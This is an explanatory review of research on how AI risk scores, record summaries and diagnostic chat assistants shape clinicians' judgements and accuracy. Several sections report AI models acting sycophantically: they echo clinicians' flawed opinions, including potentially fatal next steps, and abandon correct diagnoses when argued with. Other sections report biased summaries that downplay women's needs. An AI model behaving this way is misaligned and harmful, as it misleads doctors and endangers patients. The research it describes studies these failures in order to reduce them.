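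Some critics object that Pozzi idealises medicine without scores. She herself cites evidence that clinicians often underestimate women's pain and undertreat Black patients because of false beliefs about how much pain they can endure. A low score might help such a patient by reassuring a doctor who would otherwise distrust her. Scores should be compared with the judgement of real doctors, and Pozzi's argument can't establish which is fairer to patients. Another commentary, *Ubuntu as a complementary perspective for addressing epistemic (in)justice* (2023), notes that she offers no solutions. It proposes drawing on Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition that emphasises people's dependence on one another.

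### Changing the label and keeping the patient the same

Patients' stories suggest that some clinicians do treat the score as a rule. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, Elizabeth Amirault described a hospital visit in Indiana in 2022, when she was in severe pain and awaiting a scan before a hip replacement. She recalled a nurse practitioner saying, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." If she remembers correctly, he did what the manual forbids. Pozzi also cites a study reporting that more patients have been refused treatment or dropped by their doctors because of the drug databases. Neither the stories nor the study shows what would have happened if the clinicians had seen the same prescriptions without a score.

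An experiment can separate the two by changing a patient's label and keeping everything else the same. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) did this with an invented drug and disease. In the first experiment, 105 doctors recruited online decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. In fact, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

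The doctors saw the result after each decision, so they could have discovered that the labels were meaningless. They generally didn't, and the labels still influenced whom they treated. Their attitudes to AI made no clear difference. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors didn't notice that either.

A label can seem to confirm itself in this way. Suppose a doctor treats 80% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 50% of the others. At the recovery rates from the first experiment, 60% of the first group and 45% of the second will recover, although the drug works equally well in both. Similarly, a doctor who refuses opioids to everyone with a high Narx Score never finds out how many of them would have used the drugs safely. But the label in this experiment described how patients' bodies respond to a drug, not whether they were honest, and the patients gave no account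 for anyone to believe or doubt.

Research on the wording of medical notes bears more directly on whether clinicians believe their patients. In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu and colleagues (2018) gave 413 medical students and junior doctors one of two notes about the same invented man with sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain. Both notes gave the same medical facts, but one used stigmatising language. Those who read it had more negative attitudes towards him and chose less aggressive treatment for his pain. A score beside the vital signs could have a similar effect, or a stronger one if it seems more objective than a colleague's remark. The effect could also be weaker, since a score isn't worded as an accusation.

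The same design would work for NarxCare. Researchers could show doctors the same patient and list of prescriptions, and randomly add a score of 210, 671 or no score. They would then ask each doctor how severe she thinks the pain is and, separately, what she would prescribe. If a high score changed only the prescription, fear of regulators or concern about overdose would be a better explanation than disbelief.

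### When a flag starts a conversation

A suicide-risk flag also describes what a person might do, but the usual response is to ask the patient about it. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of showing such a flag in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff didn't routinely screen every patient. Their model used diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic details to estimate each patient's chance of attempting suicide within 30 days. The estimate was 2% or more in 596 of 7,732 visits.

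In about half of those visits, chosen at random, a pop-up interrupted the clinician. In the rest, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel.

| | Pop-up | Side panel |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Clinicians who saw the pop-up were about 11 times as likely to choose an assessment (odds ratio 17.7, plausible range 6.4 to 48.8). Because there were 121 decisions but only 63 recorded assessments, it is somewhat unclear how many conversations took place. Still, a year earlier, clinicians in the same clinics recorded an assessment in only 8% of visits with similar patients, so the pop-up probably led to some assessments that would not have happened otherwise. The rate with the side panel was no higher than that 8%.

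The trial can't show whether those conversations prevented any suicides. It was too small, and Walsh and colleagues found no record of a suicide attempt in either group over the next 30 days. The model's average estimate was a little over 3% per patient, which would mean about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but the model probably overestimated the risk. The assessments can't explain the absence of attempts, because the side-panel group had none either, and clinicians there rarely asked about suicide.

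A false alarm from a suicide flag may lead to a few awkward minutes, whereas one from an opioid score can leave someone without pain relief. But a suicide flag can also affect how far a clinician believes the patient. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes the usual procedure in three health systems, where a clinician may stop asking once the patient denies having suicidal thoughts. The model being tested in the trial gives her a reason to keep asking. That could help a patient who was too ashamed to answer honestly the first time, but one who did answer honestly could have no way to convince her if she trusts the flag more than anything he says.

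## AI summaries and chat assistants that describe the patient in words

A language model can describe the patient in words, a task that a risk score leaves to the clinician. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes MedAgentBrief, a tool that Stanford doctors tried in 2025. Its summaries include a "patient one-liner", the kind of summary Bowen calls a problem representation. A doctor who doesn't know the patient may read it before forming her own.

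### Two accurate summaries of one record

Suppose the record of the 79-year-old woman who fell contains these facts:

- She takes apixaban, a drug that makes bleeding more likely.
- She has had two urinary infections in the past year.
- She fell at home and has a bruise above her left ear.
- Her temperature this morning was 37.8 °C.
- Her daughter says she became confused this afternoon.

One summary might read: "79-year-old woman with two urinary infections in the past year, in hospital after a fall. Temperature 37.8 °C this morning. Newly confused this afternoon." Another might read: "79-year-old woman on apixaban, in hospital after a fall that left a bruise above her left ear. Newly confused this afternoon."

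Both summaries are true, but the first suggests an infection, and a doctor who reads it will probably send urine and blood for culture. The second suggests a bleed inside the skull, which calls for an urgent scan.

Most of the difference comes from which facts each summary includes, but including all five wouldn't make a summary neutral. A summary that opens with the infections and lists apixaban eighth of nine medicines still points towards infection. Wording can also mislead. If nobody asked the woman whether she hit her head, "no head injury reported" is literally true, but most readers will assume somebody asked.

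Checking each statement against the record doesn't solve this. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes how the Stanford tool writes a first draft from the admission note and the last progress note, then works through the other notes in date order, adding important information and linking each new statement to its source. A final step looks for claims that the notes don't support. That step could remove an invented fever, but both summaries of the woman would pass it. Starting with those two notes might also favour the first and last accounts of a patient, since the notes in between can only modify an existing draft.

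### The argument that accuracy is not enough

Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argued in *JAMA* in January 2024 that an AI summary's length, organisation and tone "could all nudge clinician interpretations" and the decisions that follow (reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, 2024). The same record can produce different summaries because there is no single correct choice of what to include or in what order, and because language models generate text partly by chance.

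In one example, a model summarises a report of chills and a cough and adds the word "fever". Together, the three symptoms fit a doctor's mental picture of an illness such as pneumonia. The example shows a weakness of accuracy scores, because one wrong word in a long summary hardly lowers the score but could change the diagnosis. It doesn't show that a fully accurate summary can mislead, because adding "fever" is a factual error.

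Goodman and her co-authors wanted developers to test summaries in clinical use before wide release. According to EHRIntelligence, they also wanted standards that cover small but important errors and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They worried that many of these tools would escape review by the US Food and Drug Administration because they produce general text instead of a specific prediction. Their article was an argument, and they did not measure how summaries affect doctors.

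*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) provides some evidence that models frame identical facts differently depending on the person's sex. Rickman took 617 descriptions of older people's care needs from a London council's records and made a copy of each with the person's sex changed. Four models then summarised both versions. Google's Gemma gave more space to men's physical and mental health, described men's needs more directly and more often played down women's. Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference between the sexes on any measure.

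Both were small models from 2024, and Rickman compared the words in the summaries, not the care people received. But councils allocate care by need, so a woman could get less help if her summary makes her needs sound milder. A social worker reading only that summary could not tell that the same needs sounded worse in a man's summary.

### Counting what is missing

Most later studies counted errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors at the University of California San Diego commented on 147 AI summaries of patients' notes. The researchers counted 71 positive comments, 46 about missing information and five about invented or wrong information. One summary left out that a woman was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the summarised notes.

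Another summary changed the severity of a patient's narrowed heart valve, from "severe" to "moderate" according to Kahl and colleagues' table, but from "moderate" to "severe" according to their text. A third left out a woman's premenstrual disorder, for which her medicines had been changed, and the doctor who noticed wondered whether the model was biased against women's symptoms. One case isn't enough to tell, but Rickman's method of swapping the patient's sex could be used to find out.

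These figures count doctors' comments, so they exclude any omissions the doctors didn't notice. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could process so little text that one summary covered only two notes. Newer models can process far more, which should prevent some omissions, but the omitted transplant assessment was in a note the tool had processed.

The Stanford trial used a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but doctors still found omissions in 25 of the 100 summaries they gave feedback on, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two. They judged that 88 of the summaries had no potential for harm even without editing. TechTarget reports that one common kind of omission was leaving out uncertainty about the diagnosis or the other diagnoses that doctors were considering. This can make a diagnosis look settled when the doctors were still unsure.

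The doctors rated only one summary as likely to cause moderate harm. It described a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but didn't mention that the course was finished, so someone reading it later could think the patient should still be taking them (Stanford University, 2026). Two investigators reviewed the case and decided that it posed no risk.

The Stanford researchers note that doctors could spot the omissions when they reviewed the summaries. But those doctors were preparing discharge documents for patients on their own unit. A family doctor who receives the document may know nothing else about the hospital stay.

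Clinicians also disagree about what counts as an omission. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 25 AI summaries of hospital stays, checking the ten most likely omissions that a detection tool had found in each. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84. This fits Goodman's point that there is no single correct selection. The omissions still aren't trivial, since both clinicians agreed on at least one in 24 of the 25 summaries.

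Clinicians can miss what an AI summary leaves out even when they have the original notes open. In a small experiment for *CARE* (2026), three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, read the source and marked important sentences that the AI summary had omitted. They independently marked 52.2% of the omissions that the software had flagged. Some of the other flags may have been unimportant, so the clinicians didn't necessarily miss 48% of the real omissions.

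Summaries written by clinicians also leave things out. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, clinicians rated the AI summaries better at avoiding important omissions. But only 40.5% agreed that the AI summaries were free of superfluous material, compared with 91.9% for the clinicians' summaries. A model can avoid omissions by including almost everything, but readers may then miss the facts that matter.

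*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports the opposite result on completeness. Its 22 reviewers, who didn't know who had written each summary, found the AI's summaries of 100 hospital stays more concise but less comprehensive than doctors' summaries. They rated the two about equally overall. Whether an AI summary leaves out more than a doctor's seems to depend on the tool and the task.

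### Do summaries change what doctors plan?

An omission matters most if it changes a decision, and few studies have measured whether omissions do. The best evidence of benefit is a preprint, *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes* (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked doctors in Norway to read three real, anonymised records of patients with complex needs, then write a summary and a care plan for each. The 90 doctors who contributed data had notes from one source, notes from several sources, or notes from several sources plus summaries and visual displays from a tool called DigiTeam.

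Extra notes alone made no clear difference. Doctors who used DigiTeam scored 6.5 points higher on criteria experts had set beforehand than doctors who had notes from several sources, and they took no longer. So a selective presentation can help doctors produce better plans. But the trial tested the summaries and visual displays together, so their effects can't be separated, and the result may not apply to text from a language model.

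A doctor who finds a mistake in a good summary may also stop using it. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, summaries didn't significantly reduce the time doctors took to answer questions about a record. The doctors' comments suggest that some ignored the summaries entirely after noticing errors they considered minor, which would be underreliance if the rest of the summary was sound.

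Trials often measure things other than what doctors overlook. The registration for UCLA's randomised trial of Epic's summaries, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, lists outcomes such as doctors' workload, time and satisfaction. All three could improve even if a doctor overlooked the apixaban.

### Notes drafted from a recorded visit

Some tools record a consultation and draft the note, so they can influence the record that every later summary draws on. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked a simulated patient, "could you hear any voices", and the software wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician was pleased with the translation into psychiatric language.

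The paper warns that this wording may imply a formal assessment that didn't take place. A colleague reading the note could reasonably treat hallucinations as ruled out, when the patient had only answered one informal question. The note wouldn't show this, and a summary of it would repeat the same impression. The study collected opinions about the software and didn't test whether its wording changed anyone's diagnosis.

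### What a reader can detect

Some problems are visible in the summary itself, while others only come to light in the original record or outside it.

| Problem | Visible in the summary alone? | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory or muddled statements | Usually | The notes behind those statements |
| No mention of something the reader expects, such as allergies | Yes, if she thinks to look | The relevant part of the record |
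| A plausible addition, such as "fever" | No | The note the statement came from |
| A believable change in severity | No | The original result or note |
| A missing fact she has no reason to expect | No | The whole record |
| Misleading order or emphasis | Rarely | The whole record |
| A symptom reported as absent when nobody properly asked | No | The recording, the patient or the clinician who was there |

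Linking each statement in a summary to its source helps clinicians catch additions and changes in severity, but not omissions, because a missing fact has no statement to link. Reading the whole record would reveal more omissions, but it would take up the time the summary was meant to save.

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns that a fluent summary may leave out an allergy, a failed treatment or a relevant negative finding, and recommends that clinicians be able to verify high-risk items. An experienced doctor can catch some omissions by routinely looking up the facts most likely to change her plan. If an older patient has fallen, for example, she would check for blood-thinning drugs even if the summary points to infection.

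### When the clinician's own opinion comes back

A doctor who types a question into a chat assistant summarizes the patient herself. She might enter, "79, two recent urinary infections, temperature 37.8, now confused, probably sepsis." The assistant can't consider the apixaban because she left it out. It may also repeat her diagnosis, and she may then treat the repetition as independent support. Everett and colleagues' trial suggested this could happen when doctors pasted in their answers.

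The fullest test of this is *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, March 2026). The study tested eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It also varied how much some of the models reasoned before answering, which gave 21 versions to compare.

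The researchers gave each version every case in three forms and collected 20 answers to each. One form contained only the case, and another added an expert's possible diagnoses and next steps. The third added a flawed opinion, which left out the correct diagnosis and suggested next steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly choose. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

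The models' answers moved towards the clinician's anyway. The share containing at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

Expert opinion made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, but some of that gain may come from copying, because the diagnosis was on the expert's list. The flawed opinion lowered that likelihood by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. All the models received the full case, so the experiment doesn't measure the further harm a doctor could do by leaving out an important fact.

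Clinicians also graded the flawed next steps by how badly each could hurt a patient. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of their 20 answers, and GPT-4o repeated 77.8%.

Lopez and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 answers.** This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps.
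- **Telling the model that the clinician was unsure or inexperienced.** For GPT-5 without extra reasoning, this recovered the 10.4 points of accuracy lost to flawed opinions, and the benefit of expert opinions remained. It didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps.
- **Giving the model more time to reason.** This reduced GPT-5's loss of accuracy to between 1.7 and 4.4 points, but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

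When a model agrees too readily, Lopez and colleagues also recommend getting its view before sharing one's own. The doctor can still write down her answer first if she keeps it out of the chat. If she has already shared it, she can start a new chat and enter only the facts. She can't tell from the assistant's answer alone whether it reached her diagnosis independently.

An assistant may also change its diagnosis when a doctor argues with it. Researchers gave models scripted arguments for a different diagnosis. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the argument favoured the right diagnosis, but it also switched 97% of the time when it was right and the argument favoured a plausible wrong one.

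The likelihood ratio from the sepsis example can measure how strongly such agreement supports the doctor's view. For GPT-4o it is 100/97, or about 1.03. If either the doctor or the model is right, and she starts out 50% sure that she is, the model's agreement should make her only about 51% sure. GPT-5 with extra reasoning switched its answer in about 27% of cases when it was wrong and 6% or 7% when it was right. That gives a ratio of about 4, so its agreement should raise her confidence from 50% to about 80%. However, it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the valid corrections.

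The conversations were simulated, and Lopez and colleagues didn't measure whether a repeated opinion made doctors more confident or changed how they treated patients. Measuring those effects requires experiments like the trials of wrong chatbot advice.

### One vivid detail

A model can also give too much weight to a single fact when nobody has offered an opinion. *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, a 2026 preprint by Nadkarni and Omar, compared clinicians with 22 models on this tendency. In one version of a case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and muscle aches for five days, and the most likely diagnosis is an ordinary respiratory infection. The other version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago, which raises the possibility of malaria. The researchers still judged the ordinary infection more likely.

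The clinicians and the models chose the most probable diagnosis from the same four options:

| On the 21 cases that clinicians saw | Chose the misleading diagnosis, without the detail | With the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and medical students | 2.0% | 27.8% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% |
| Three strongest models | 0.1% | 59.4% |

The clinicians' results are interim and come from 47 people, including medical students. The researchers also switched off the models' extra reasoning, so the models might do better in ordinary use.

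The choice of cases also matters. Across all 100 cases, the added detail raised the rate at which the three strongest models chose the misleading diagnosis from 22.6% to 50.7%. This 28-point rise is about half the rise on the 21 cases that clinicians saw. Clinicians did not see the other 79, so the size of the gap between clinicians and models is uncertain.

The test covered only the most probable diagnosis, not what a doctor should rule out, so a wrong answer wouldn't always be a bad decision on a ward. For example, a doctor should usually test a feverish traveller from Nigeria for malaria even if a common virus is more likely, because untreated malaria can kill.

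The models' instructions had a large effect on their diagnoses. The three strongest models chose the misleading diagnosis in 25.6% of the 100 cases with the added detail when the researchers told them to prioritize common causes and the whole picture, and in 73.5% when the instructions stressed rare and serious diseases. Two assistants built on the same model could therefore give a doctor different diagnoses for the same patient if their developers wrote different instructions, which the doctor may never see.

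## What wrong advice does to clinicians' accuracy

A tool that is sometimes wrong can still make clinicians more accurate overall, because it also corrects some of their mistakes. The outcome depends on how often each of them is right when the other is wrong, and on how often the clinician switches to the tool's answer:

net change in accuracy = (share of cases where only the tool is right × rate of switching to it) − (share of cases where only the clinician is right × rate of switching to it)

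Here "the clinician is right" means she would have got the case right without the tool. Cases that she and the tool would both get right don't affect the sum. Neither do cases that both would get wrong, because swapping one wrong answer for another leaves accuracy unchanged.

### The same habit at two hospitals

Suppose doctors at a hospital use software to help them read chest X-rays. In 15% of cases, the software is right and the doctor's initial reading is wrong. In another 8%, the doctor is right and the software is wrong. The doctors switch to the software's answer in half of the cases where it would correct them and in 40% of the cases where it would mislead them. Their accuracy rises by 15% × 0.5 − 8% × 0.4 = 4.3 percentage points.

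The second hospital has older X-ray machines, and the software reads their images badly. There, the software is right and the doctor wrong in 8% of cases, and the doctor is right and the software wrong in 20%. These doctors switch to the software's answer at the same rates as those at the first hospital, but their accuracy changes by 8% × 0.5 − 20% × 0.4, a loss of 4 percentage points.

| Change in accuracy if doctors | First hospital | Second hospital |
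|---|---|---|
| Keep their present habit | +4.3 points | −4 points |
| Always follow the software | +7 points | −12 points |
| Follow it only when it is right | +15 points | +8 points |

At these switching rates, the software helps if the cases only it gets right are at least 0.8 times as common as the cases only the doctor gets right. That ratio is 1.9 at the first hospital and 0.4 at the second, so the software helps only at the first. A doctor can't tell from her own cases whether the software is helping unless she regularly learns how they turned out.

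Telling doctors to be more sceptical would suit the second hospital but could easily backfire at the first. Doctors at the first hospital lose 7.5 points through underreliance, by keeping wrong answers that the software would have corrected, and only 3.2 through overreliance. Doctors at the second lose 4 points through underreliance and 8 through overreliance.

A single hospital can also have both kinds of patients. If four-fifths resemble those at the first hospital and one-fifth resemble those at the second, overall accuracy rises by 2.6 points. The hospital could truthfully report an improvement even though a fifth of its patients got worse care than before.

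Few studies count both switches from wrong answers to right ones and switches from right to wrong, as Rosbach and colleagues did for their pathologists. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a 2026 study by Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 65 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their answers, but not whether it had improved them.

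### A model with a built-in bias

The best-known experiment on wrong advice, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), predates the spread of chat assistants. It tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged the likelihood that each of three diseases was a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting lung disease, usually due to smoking).

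The clinicians assessed two of the cases without AI, to establish their baseline accuracy. Six cases came with an AI's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. In the ninth case, according to The Hospitalist, the clinicians saw advice from a hypothetical colleague.

Each biased model made the same mistake about one kind of patient every time. One always predicted heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, according to a copy of the trial's registration posted by Syfrah. Another treated old age as a sign of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of that model's X-rays, on which the software highlighted the bones instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient didn't have.

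| Cases | Accuracy or change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 73.0% | 68.3% to 77.8% |
| With the ordinary model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| With a biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |

These figures come from clinicians who saw only the predictions. Others also saw an image of what the model had relied on, but this made no clear difference to the harm from biased models. Clinicians made three judgements per patient, so a fall of 11.3 points in accuracy means about one more wrong judgement for every three patients.

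A biased prediction lowered clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as an ordinary one raised it. If both effects stayed the same size whatever the mix of cases, a tool would lower accuracy overall once more than about 20% of its predictions were biased. Half of the predictions in the experiment were biased, so clinicians scored about 4 points lower across all six AI cases than on their own. That average depends on the cases the researchers chose, so it doesn't predict how a real product would affect accuracy.

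The clinicians also saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. A doctor who used the heart-failure model for months might realise that it gave the same answer for every heavy patient. But she might also see few such patients, or never learn which of them had something else.

### The same advice from a person or a computer

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment on whether doctors follow wrong advice because it comes from a computer. The researchers gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who also read X-rays but with less training. Each image came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. The researchers chose two images at random to have wrong advice, and the advice for the other six was correct.

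Human experts had written all the advice. The researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist, so any difference between the groups would be due to the label.

The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI. But whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI didn't significantly affect their accuracy or that of the other doctors, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. A doctor's stated trust in AI may therefore be a poor predictor of whether its mistakes will affect her.

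Whether the advice was correct mattered far more. Radiologists were 40.1 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors were 37.5 points more accurate. Both groups were less confident when their diagnoses were wrong, so some doctors who followed wrong advice may have had doubts they didn't act on.

Gaube and colleagues also call doctors "susceptible" if they gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors were susceptible, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others rejected all the wrong advice they saw.

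These groups may not be real types of doctor, because each participant saw only two pieces of wrong advice. The percentages imply that radiologists gave wrong diagnoses in about half of those cases. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of being wrong in each case, 25% would have been wrong twice and 25% right twice, which is close to what happened. The figures for the other doctors also look much like what chance would produce. To identify its susceptible doctors, a hospital would have to test each one on many more cases.

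Training in the task seems to help. Going by the percentages, the radiologists correctly diagnosed about 50% of the cases where the advice was wrong, compared with 38% for the other doctors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a similar pattern among nearly 800 people, from members of the public to family doctors, who used an AI for skin conditions. The influence of the AI's explanations fell sharply with clinical training but didn't disappear.

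*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a 2026 preprint by Leroy, Lee and colleagues, reports that when the diagnostic software was wrong, trainees were right in 0% of cases and fully trained clinicians in 67%. But the study's percentages are consistent only if the 0% refers to four decisions and the 67% to six. The overall difference in accuracy, 57% with the software and 67% without it, could also easily be due to chance.

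### Planted errors in a chatbot's answers

The first two experiments used predictions and short suggestions. A chat assistant gives its reasons in fluent prose, which could make its mistakes harder to spot. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically.

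*Trust or Verify* (2025) is the protocol for a study in which doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. They could use ordinary references and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the recommendations as the model had written them. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. The protocol says the errors should be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

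Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the registration by Akhtar and colleagues (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or contradicted each one, their first-choice diagnosis and sensible next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
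| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If those errors had no effect on the other three cases, the loss in the affected cases was twice the average loss, or about 28 points on the reasoning score. It may have been larger still among doctors who read the flawed advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

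This is good evidence that a day or two of general AI training doesn't fully protect doctors from a chatbot's mistakes. The trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect, because all the doctors had received it. The same group has since run a trial of behavioural nudges, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

The harm done by the wrong advice is harder to measure, because both groups had access to ChatGPT. If the same doctors would have scored 79% without it, the unaltered advice raised their scores by about 6 points and the flawed advice lowered them by about 6. But if they would have scored 73%, the flawed advice did no net harm, and the whole difference between the groups came from the benefit of the unaltered advice.

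Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A misleading letter from a specialist might have lowered the scores just as much. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a person or a book. So it shows that a chatbot's errors can mislead doctors, but it doesn't show that doctors defer to a chatbot because it is a machine, which is what the term "automation bias" implies.

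The results from Gaube and colleagues support this objection, since doctors in that study did about equally badly whether the wrong advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. But that advice consisted of short suggestions about X-rays. A long, confident explanation from a chatbot might influence doctors more or less than the same text signed by a colleague.

To settle the question, researchers could randomly assign doctors to see no advice, advice labelled as a chatbot's, or the same advice labelled as a colleague's. Each kind of advice would be right in some cases and wrong in others. In the cases with wrong advice, comparing the chatbot group with the unadvised group would show the total harm. Comparing it with the colleague group would show how much of that harm depends on the advice seeming to come from a machine. Each existing experiment has only part of this design:

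| Experiment | Cases with wrong advice | Comparison without advice | Same advice credited to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 | No | Yes |
| *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* | 8 of 16 | Yes | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 | Yes | No |
| Pakistan trial | 3 of 6 in one group | No | No |

If wrong advice is equally harmful whether it comes from software or a colleague, it would be more useful for hospitals to encourage clinicians to check all advice against the patient than to warn them about AI in particular. But software could still cause more mistakes than colleagues do. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after their own first look at a case, whereas software can give advice on every case before they have looked at it.

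### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

Researchers who plant errors in a tool's advice can choose cases that doctors would otherwise get right. A tool's natural errors are more likely to occur in difficult cases, where the doctor might have been wrong without the tool. The second term of the formula counts only cases where the doctor would have been right, so a natural error may reduce accuracy less than a planted one.

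*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides data on natural errors. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctor couldn't see them.

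When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong and visible, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as their first choice in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). They also gave the assistant's wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%) where they couldn't see it. Seeing the suggestion therefore seems to explain only about 17 points of the 57%, so the 57% alone would overstate overreliance. Even the 17-point difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 3 points fewer shared errors to 37 points more.

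The study's counts are also enough to estimate every part of the formula, assuming that a doctor's first diagnosis was right whenever it matched a correct suggestion and wrong whenever it didn't match one.

| First diagnosis correct | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Assistant wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

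The assistant was right in 62% of all consultations. Without its help, doctors missed 36% of the cases it got right, so only the assistant was right in about 22% of consultations. Seeing its suggestion seems to have led doctors to the right answer in roughly half of those. Only the doctor was right in about 11% of consultations, and the suggestion seems to have led doctors to a wrong answer in about 60% of those. This works out to a net gain of about 4 percentage points (22% × 0.49 − 11% × 0.60).

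This estimate is rough because one cell of the table contains only six correct diagnoses. The actual rise in correct first diagnoses was similar, from 50.8% to 56.4%, and could also have been due to chance. Still, the estimate shows why a tool can be wrong in more than a third of cases and do no harm overall. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors would usually have been wrong without it, so its bad advice could lower their accuracy less.

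The study's main result was clearer. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, their list included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The plausible range for that 12.3-point gain was 2.7 to 22.6 points. Submitting a list makes it easier to be counted correct, because doctors can add the assistant's suggestion without dropping their own. Wrong advice reduces accuracy more when they have to choose a single diagnosis.

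The benefit was concentrated in the hardest quarter of cases, where the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points. In the easiest quarter, it seems to have lowered accuracy by about 8 points. Some of this contrast may be an artefact, because the researchers defined difficulty by how badly the unaided doctors had done. A case where those doctors were unlucky would count as hard, and the assistant would appear to have helped with it. But the pattern makes sense, since doctors are more often right about easy cases to begin with, and a doctor who already has the right answer would be wrong if she changed it.

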